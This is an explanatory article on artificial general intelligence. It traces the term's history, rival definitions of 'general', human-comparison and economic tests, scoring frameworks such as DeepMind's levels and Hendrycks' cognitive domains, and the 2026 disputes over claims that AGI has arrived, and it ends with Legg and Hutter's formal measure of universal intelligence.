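# Artificial general intelligence as a goal without an agreed method

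## What the term AGI says and what it leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad intelligence that can cope with many kinds of problem, including kinds its makers did not prepare it for. Researchers agree on roughly that much and little more. The founders of AI research had such a machine in mind in the 1950s, most of their successors turned to more tractable work, and several large companies now pursue it openly. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which backs the field's own conference and journal, pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and added that no generally accepted empirical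 test for AGI exists.

Arguments about AGI often confuse objectives, architectures, methods and paradigms. Suppose a company decides that its next vehicle must travel at 300 kilometers an hour. That speed is the objective, which is what the vehicle must do to count as a success. It doesn't determine whether the engineers should fit a piston engine, an electric motor or a rocket. The vehicle's architecture is the choice of parts, what each part does and how they connect. The method is the whole procedure the engineers use to try to reach the target speed, from the first drawings to the changes they make after a failed run. A paradigm is the set of assumptions the engineers share about what to build, which problems are worth solving and how to judge success. Railway engineers, unlike aircraft engineers, assume that vehicles run on rails, that the problems worth solving concern wheels and track,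 and that a timed run on a measured stretch of line shows who has succeeded.

The same terms apply to AI, where the method also includes the data and the training. Two teams can use the same architecture but different methods. If they start from the same neural network and one trains it on chess games while the other trains it on newspapers, they can end up with very different machines. An objective can also implicitly restrict the method. If the company had asked for 9,000 engine revolutions per minute instead of a speed, it would have ruled out the rocket before design began.

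### Where the term came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" appears in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom. He feared that self-copying factories, or a war economy that ran without people, would tempt evenly matched powers to strike first. AGI mattered to his argument because it could replace people in production and command. He used the term for machines that would equal or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

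Gubrud then left the design open. He wrote that such systems might copy the human brain but did not have to, and that they needed neither consciousness nor any other ability irrelevant to their job. What mattered was that they could replace human brains in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. This makes sense for someone who was comparing arsenals, since a rival's automated factory is just as dangerous however it works inside. The word "complexity" in his definition does not fit this approach. Requiring a system to match the brain in complexity restricts how it is built, and would exclude a simple program that ran a factory well. Gubrud probably did not intend anything so strict, given what he wrote next, but the slip shows how easily a remark about mechanism gets into a definition of ability.

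The research field got its name independently of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that he knew the title would cause trouble and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

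The main competitor was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence", by contrast, recalled the *g* factor, psychologists' name for the common element behind a person's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel still found the new name imperfect, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is.

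In *Artificial General Intelligence* (published at the end of 2006 with a 2007 copyright date), Goertzel and Pennachin said they were naming a body of work that had no name, and they defined its aim loosely. An AGI would solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve problems unknown to it at its creation. It would also have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Gubrud's 1997 definition had expressly not required qualities of that kind. A machine that could run any factory or army but had no notion of itself would therefore be an AGI by Gubrud's definition, but arguably not by Goertzel and Pennachin's.

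In May 2006, some months before the book came out, Goertzel's institute held a two-day workshop on AGI in Washington. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who spoke there, reports that around 40 researchers attended. They agreed neither on a definition of AGI nor on how to achieve it, Wang (2007) writes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction with the same title as the book. The range of speakers listed in KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) is consistent with this. Hugo de Garis wanted to evolve small neural circuits and assemble them into a brain. Steve Grand was known for simulated creatures in a computer game, and Wang was building a reasoning program on a logic of his own. Wang writes that the attendees did agree that intelligence should be studied as one many-sided whole.

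The field has had its own conferences since 2008 and its own journal since 2009, but these did not bring agreement. In their *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel found no consensus on the objective or the methodology, and thought that a shared attitude more or less held the field together. Wang's online introduction, last updated in February 2026, still describes a research community that has not yet converged on a common objective or technology.

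### What "general" was meant to exclude

The term AGI was a reaction against what Goertzel and Pennachin called "narrow AI", programs that each carry out one specialized task, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving a car. By the early 2000s most AI research was of this kind. Wang and Goertzel trace this to the failure of earlier attempts at a general thinking machine, such as the General Problem Solver from AI's early decades and Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s. These fell short of their goals, and researchers grew wary of large ambitions. Many thought this retreat was healthy because it replaced intuition with theorems and careful experiments. Wang and Goertzel acknowledged the practical gains but saw little progress toward the original goal. Wang writes that many in the new community saw AGI as the original AI, with the "G" added because specialists had taken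 over the older name.

The "G" excludes systems that do only one thing, but it does not exclude any technique. Goertzel and Pennachin sorted approaches to AI into eight families, including symbolic, neural, evolutionary and "integrative" ones, and said the same families applied to both narrow and general projects. The older term "artificial intelligence" was just as loose. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender recalls that the 1955 proposal that introduced the term covered programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and machines that improve themselves. In her view, it was a marketing term from the beginning, applied to a diverse set of problems. One can doubt that the motive was marketing and still accept that the problems were diverse.

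However, most of the people who adopted the term AGI did have a view about method. Wang and Goertzel report that they believed nobody could build a general system by combining special-purpose ones, and that a project should start from a blueprint of the whole. This may be right, but the term doesn't imply it. If someone combined a thousand specialist programs and the resulting system handled problems that none of its makers had foreseen, the way it was built would be a poor reason to deny that it was general.

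### Four readings of "general"

Even with narrow systems out of the way, "general" has no single meaning. Wang distinguishes four, and they set very different bars.

Wang observes that no AGI researcher has proposed a system that *can solve all problems*, although critics have attacked the field for that goal. He calls this literal reading of "general" naive. Such a system is also impossible, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Wang and Goertzel tried to prevent the misunderstanding in 2007, when they wrote that an AGI need only have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience".

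Under a more popular reading, which uses people as the measure, a general system *can solve all human-solvable problems*. Wang grants that this is intuitive and widely accepted, and company definitions of AGI are mostly versions of it. He also thinks it underlies many current disputes over large language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it makes them look like the right path. Critics object that it treats humanity as the standard for all intelligence and considers only outward behavior. Turing recognized in 1950 that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. He thought this objection was strong but set it aside, because it would not matter if a machine could pass for human in conversation.

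Other researchers require that the system *can solve all computable problems*, without comparing it to people. A problem is computable if some program would reach the answer given unlimited time and memory. Finding the prime factors of a thousand-digit number is computable, because a program can try one divisor after another until it finishes, though no person could do this by hand. The requirement is modeled on AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI is not computable, so no one can run it, and critics call the standard unrealistic.

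Wang's remaining reading requires only that a general system *can try to solve all representable problems*. It can take on any problem it is able to express in its own internal language, with whatever knowledge and time it has, and it may fail. Wang's example is his own reasoning program, NARS. He claims support from cognitive science for this approach and lists the complaints that it is vague, that nobody has fully formalized it, and that the systems it admits may behave quite unlike people. A program that attempted everything and solved almost nothing would also satisfy the wording, so the reading needs an added standard for what makes an attempt good.

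These readings differ on Turing's halting problem. The literal reading requires a complete solution, which cannot exist. The human and computable readings do not require the machine to solve it, since no person and no program can solve the problem in full. On the "can try" reading, the machine should still attempt particular cases and get some of them right.

Breadth is also distinct from skill. Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates this with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Musser finds that people have lately combined breadth and skill, so "AGI" often means a machine that surpasses humans. Goertzel, who regards the human level as an arbitrary point on the scale, had earlier proposed a formal measure of an intelligence's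 generality, separate from its amount.

### The main families of design

The debate over how to reach AGI has centered on five families of design. Symbolic programs store knowledge as explicit statements and apply rules to them. The General Problem Solver, for example, broke a goal into subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. The Cyc project, which began in the mid-1980s, has had trained staff enter common-sense knowledge as logical formulas. Neural networks consist of many simple numerical units rather than explicit statements, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the outputs fit the examples.

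A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favor the actions that earned more reward. Cognitive architectures divide the mind into fixed parts, such as memory, perception and action selection, and specify how they work together, usually based on a psychological theory. ACT-R, one of the best known, stores much of its knowledge as if-then rules. When several rules fit the situation, it uses an equation to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of each and picks the most useful.

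These families describe different aspects of a system, and developers mix them. Reinforcement learning is a way of training that doesn't specify an architecture, a cognitive architecture is mainly a plan of the parts, and an LLM pairs a type of network with a method for training it. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train LLMs further, and ACT-R combines symbolic rules with numerical equations.

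Each of Wang's examples nevertheless fits one of his readings fairly closely. LLMs fit the human standard, AIXI the computable one, and NARS the readiness to try anything it can represent. Wang built NARS, so he is not neutral, but readers can see the pattern without sharing his preference. He later sorted definitions of intelligence into five types, each with matching designs. If researchers choose their definition along with their design, they may disagree about method partly because they disagree about the goal. Why, then, has no method of building AGI won general agreement? And can anyone state the goal precisely without favoring a method, the way a target speed in kilometers per hour leaves the choice of engine open but a target number of revolutions does not?

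## Defining AGI by comparison with human performance

Most definitions of AGI use human performance as the standard. People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and schools, employers and psychologists have long tested them, so these definitions can draw on many existing tests. The definitions differ considerably in what a machine has to match. Some require it to pass for a person in conversation, others require it to do a person's job, and newer proposals compare its scores on psychological tests with those of a sample of adults.

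### Conversation and work

In the imitation game, which Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered success sufficient evidence that a machine thinks, but not necessary, because he accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person. A machine that fails may therefore still be able to think, and the debate has been about how much success proves.

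Language models have since passed the Turing test. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people, Erika Johnson reports in an article for the University of California. This is at least as much a reason to doubt the test as to credit the machine. A machine that judges pick over real people is giving them the cues they look for, and those cues may have little to do with intelligence. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) had already written in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", that the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

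In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test instead. A machine would reach human level when it could do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of those jobs it could do acceptably would measure progress toward that level. Charm would help a machine less on this test because employers can check its work, such as the accounts it prepares.

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher bar than Nilsson's, which required only acceptable work. Morris and colleagues like the fact that economic value offers a possible yardstick, but they point out that emotional intelligence and artistic creativity have no clear price, and that a system's earnings would understate its ability if law or custom kept it from doing valuable work it could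 do. The charter also does not specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that it does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

"Most" is ambiguous too. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a more exact version, which *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) calls the "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes for a job if an employer tries it out and hires it without knowing it is an AI. When AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would say "transformative AI" exists, a term he prefers to AGI. Because of the weighting, a system that could replace surgeons would count for more than one that could replace the same number of cashiers.

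### The $100 billion clause

For several years, a definition of AGI also had legal force. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their partnership included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such a deal needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter.

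In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, reported the definition the companies had agreed on the year before. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profit its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. This test no longer involves human performance. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. A general system might also earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. A profit figure does suit a contract, since it is easier to check than intelligence. But Fletcher and Khan find it unclear what it means for a system to "generate" a profit, and they suspect that such a threshold rewards delay and vagueness about what a system can do.

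In October 2025, the two companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026, they said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and on the published terms neither the payments nor the license depends any longer on whether AGI exists. Willison concluded that the clause was dead, and The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported that it was gone.

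### Levels of AGI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats a machine's level of performance and its generality as independent dimensions, a distinction that a single threshold hides. He told Musser that, judged by generality alone, AGI arrived some time ago: "We got AGI when we started to have language." He and Peter Norvig had argued this in a 2023 Noema article, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. A language model trains on one task, predicting the next word, but Agüera y Arcas considers that task special because it requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. He says there is no fixed list of things one can ask a model to do once it has mastered language.

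Morris and colleagues accept the two dimensions but reject the conclusion, because they think a model that often fails at the mathematics and code it attempts is not general enough to be called AGI. They present the dimensions as a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. Most of the examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
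|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems, such as SHRDLU | "Emerging AGI": ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models on some tasks, such as short essays | "Competent AGI": not yet achieved |
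| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | "Expert AGI": not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | "Exceptional AGI": not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | "Artificial superintelligence": not yet achieved |

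A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so it can perform far better on a few. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at English writing, for instance, a system must do at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them Emerging AGI overall.

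The grid explains some disputes over whether AGI exists. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the Emerging level, several older definitions at Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system does but disagree about whether to call it AGI, because one has the Emerging level in mind and the other the Exceptional level.

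Morris and colleagues divide performance into six grades but generality into only two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality more finely in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that their five levels depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how diverse those tasks are. In the Morris scheme, Level 0 depends on whether a system counts as AI, not on how well it performs. A calculator does arithmetic better than any human, which would put it at Level 5 by performance, but Morris and colleagues place it at Level 0 because they don't regard it as AI.

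They also leave the general column unfinished, without specifying the tasks, the proportion a system must pass, or whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. They propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Anyone could then refute a claim that a system has reached a given level by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't.

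### Scoring a machine on the parts of human cognition

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used model of human mental abilities. Psychologists built the model by factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities and give each 10 points out of 100.

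| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing words to composing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
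| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points come from narrower tests. Science, for example, is worth 2 points within general knowledge. A model earns one point if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two if it is proficient in at least two of them. The top mark on two Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take, shows proficiency in physics if the model has not simply memorized the answers. To test memory storage, the tester might ask the model for a grocery list from an earlier session, or the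 name of someone it "met" the day before. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero in memory storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have scored any 2026 model. Their project website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which came out in November, still relied on their figures. The 57% score therefore describes a model that OpenAI has since replaced and does not measure how far today's systems fall short.

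#### How to combine the scores

The total is the arithmetic mean of ten percentages, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in long-term memory storage has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one of the scores is zero. The choice of mean therefore determines whether the system appears close to AGI or far from it. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case, warning that such a system would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

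Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the two averages as points on a single scale. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalized mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. Lower values of *p* penalize weak spots more heavily, until in the limit only the worst score counts. Fourati averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then gets 24 and GPT-4 gets 7, compared with arithmetic means of 58 and 27. (Fourati's arithmetic figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.)

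GPT-5 scored nothing for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16 after replacing each zero with a tiny positive number to stop the formula from collapsing. The size of that number greatly affects the result. In the example above, counting the missing memory as a millionth of full marks raises the geometric mean from 0 to 25, while counting it as a billionth raises it to 13, even though no memory test could distinguish the two amounts.

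The geometric mean also gives a strange result for people. Someone with severe amnesia may form no lasting memories and still reason and converse well. A score of zero for memory would make this person's overall score zero, but few would say that they have no general intelligence. The arithmetic mean seems too forgiving and the geometric mean too harsh, and defining AGI as matching a well-educated adult doesn't determine which to use.

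#### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones.

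Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol with three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties, ideally ones its developers have never seen and a third party has audited. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty and publish the ten results as a profile. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier measures for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. This criticism applies to Hendrycks and colleagues, who took their tests from psychology but set the pass marks themselves.

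The framework is a plan, and its example profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarcest for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They leave out speed, which makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

One of their example profiles describes a system that beats the human median on all ten faculties. They say it matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but most people would not be above the median on all ten. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities do correlate, which raises the share, but even if scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be only one person in eleven.

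### Which people, which tasks, which tools

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. These choices can determine the result before anyone tests a machine.

The definitions differ most obviously in their comparison group. Fletcher and Khan note that the company definitions could refer to the best human at each task, a random person or an average over everyone. A more demanding definition, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires a machine to surpass the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. Even the two DeepMind papers use different groups, with one comparing systems to adults who have the relevant skill and the other to a cross-section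 of adults who finished secondary school. A program that plays chess better than 60% of all adults might still lose to nearly everyone who plays regularly, so it could look above average by the second standard and poor by the first.

Most of these definitions leave out physical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. But much paid work is physical, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, has included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among his tests for AGI. The wording of the task requirement can also greatly affect forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of experts in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116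 for the full automation of labor. Both forecasts are now old, but they came from the same survey, so new evidence about AI does not explain the 69-year gap between them.

Whether to allow tools during testing is harder to settle. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off web search when they test common sense, and they regard search as a workaround that can hide a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledge that the result then depends on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

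Burnell and colleagues propose giving the human participants the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make the test informative about every ability. If both sides can search the internet for the date of a battle, the test no longer measures anyone's memory for history. Morris and colleagues would decide case by case, based on what people would do without the AI. Someone judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

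Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence about capabilities will end the disagreement, because the rival definitions do not measure the same thing. To show this, he tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions like those of Morris and Hendrycks did not, and the economic definitions could not be applied without data on how far AI had replaced labor. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and scored the claim alone, so the exact verdicts carry limited weight. He proposes that anyone who offers a definition as a public standard should also declare who wrote it, who may revise it and who profits from a particular verdict.

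### The argument that human-level intelligence is already here

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that it is possible to judge whether AI has general intelligence despite these difficulties, and concluded that current LLMs already have it. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

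As Johnson describes their argument, Chen and colleagues begin by ruling out several requirements for general intelligence. It cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, because no individual person has either. It need not work the way a human mind does or exceed human ability. It does not require a body either. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Sometimes inventing facts does not disqualify LLMs, because people have false memories. Chen and colleagues also think industry leaders have confused the issue by demanding perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody expects of an ordinary intelligent person.

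That leaves breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real competence in each. Chen and colleagues assess this by gathering evidence in tiers, as they say people do when they judge each other, rather than relying on one decisive test. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which they do not require because very few humans achieve them. They found that the leading LLMs had met the first two, and Chen said that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

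This is a strong argument against holding machines to a standard that most people would fail, but it is weaker as evidence that a machine has general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the article, argues that the question itself is flawed because human-level intelligence is a collection of abilities, not one thing that a machine either has or lacks. Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good performance on individual, often well-known tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues reached their conclusion by changing what AGI has historically meant.

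Psychologists speak of a single general intelligence, or *g*, in people because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that the debate about AI has largely ignored this research. The correlation allows a short exam to reveal a lot about a person. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember last week's conversation, so examiners don't check. The same inference is unsafe for a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories.

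The correlation also appears to some extent in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that the capabilities of many AI systems rise with the computing power used to train them, so a model that is better at one thing is often better at others. But a model can improve broadly and still have a large gap in its abilities.

Chen and colleagues could reply that a gap by human standards may only be a difference. They point out that nobody calls humans unintelligent for being unable to control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. The comparison is less convincing for memory, because a worker who forgot every instruction overnight would struggle in most jobs. Chen and colleagues themselves count practical reasoning among the domains that matter. Their tiers do not settle how much a particular weakness counts, which depends on what one wants a general system for.

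### The claims of September 2026

The dispute resumed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman said "we're there", called the release the beginning of an "AGI era", and suggested that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. He presented this as a personal view and allowed that later observers would judge, so his claim was weaker than the headlines implied. Jensen Huang had said without such qualification that AGI had arrived.

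Both statements are easy to defend under some of the definitions above. AGI came years before Astra if generality is enough, as Agüera y Arcas holds, and had come by February if Chen and colleagues are right. The claims are harder to assess under OpenAI's own charter, which would require evidence about most economically valuable work, or under Morris and colleagues' grid, where a Competent rating would require comparisons with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Two pioneers of the field were unconvinced. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself.

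The AGI Society assessed Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. Astra had some impressive results, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult math problems. Other results were well short of complete, such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Within days of the claims, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote. If correct, it would bear on Chen and colleagues' third tier, but a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The AGI Society cautions that what several systems can do together is not evidence of what one of them can do.

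Marcus answered Huang with a test he had earlier agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It listed ten very different tasks, and the two agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test, so the AGI Society had to judge Astra by other people's standards, and nobody had yet tested the model against some of them.

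## Defining intelligence without reference to humans

An IQ score shows where a person stands among other people. This works badly for machines, because one may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and each new generation shifts the average. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, therefore looked for an absolute scale that would also cover dogs, robots and chess programs. They condensed many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed it as a formula, which they called universal intelligence.

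### From a sentence to a formula

The agent is whatever chooses the actions. It is represented by a rule, π, that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The agent may be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons, and the formula doesn't describe its inner workings. The environment is everything outside the agent, represented by the same kind of rule, μ. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

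Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they land the player guesses how many will be heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are heavily biased, another guess is better, and a good player notices this after a while and switches. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward.

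Rewards replace instructions, which a dog or an unfamiliar machine might not understand. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, which can be anything from winning at chess to solving a puzzle.

An agent's success in one environment is the total reward it can expect there. This total depends on how early rewards are weighed against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another experiments for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. To avoid picking a cutoff, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then sets how much early and late success is worth, and the expected total, *V*(π, μ), always lies between 0 and 1.

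They take the "wide range" to be every computable environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a program could calculate. Coin tosses qualify, because a program can calculate the odds even though it cannot predict the outcome. There are infinitely many such environments, and giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite, so some have to count for more than others.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. They measure an environment's complexity by *K*(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random digits generally need a program about as long as the string. An environment's weight is 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit halves it. This weight equals the probability of producing the shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

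Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5. The examiner marks 58 as wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

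Universal intelligence is the sum of an agent's expected rewards in all these environments, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

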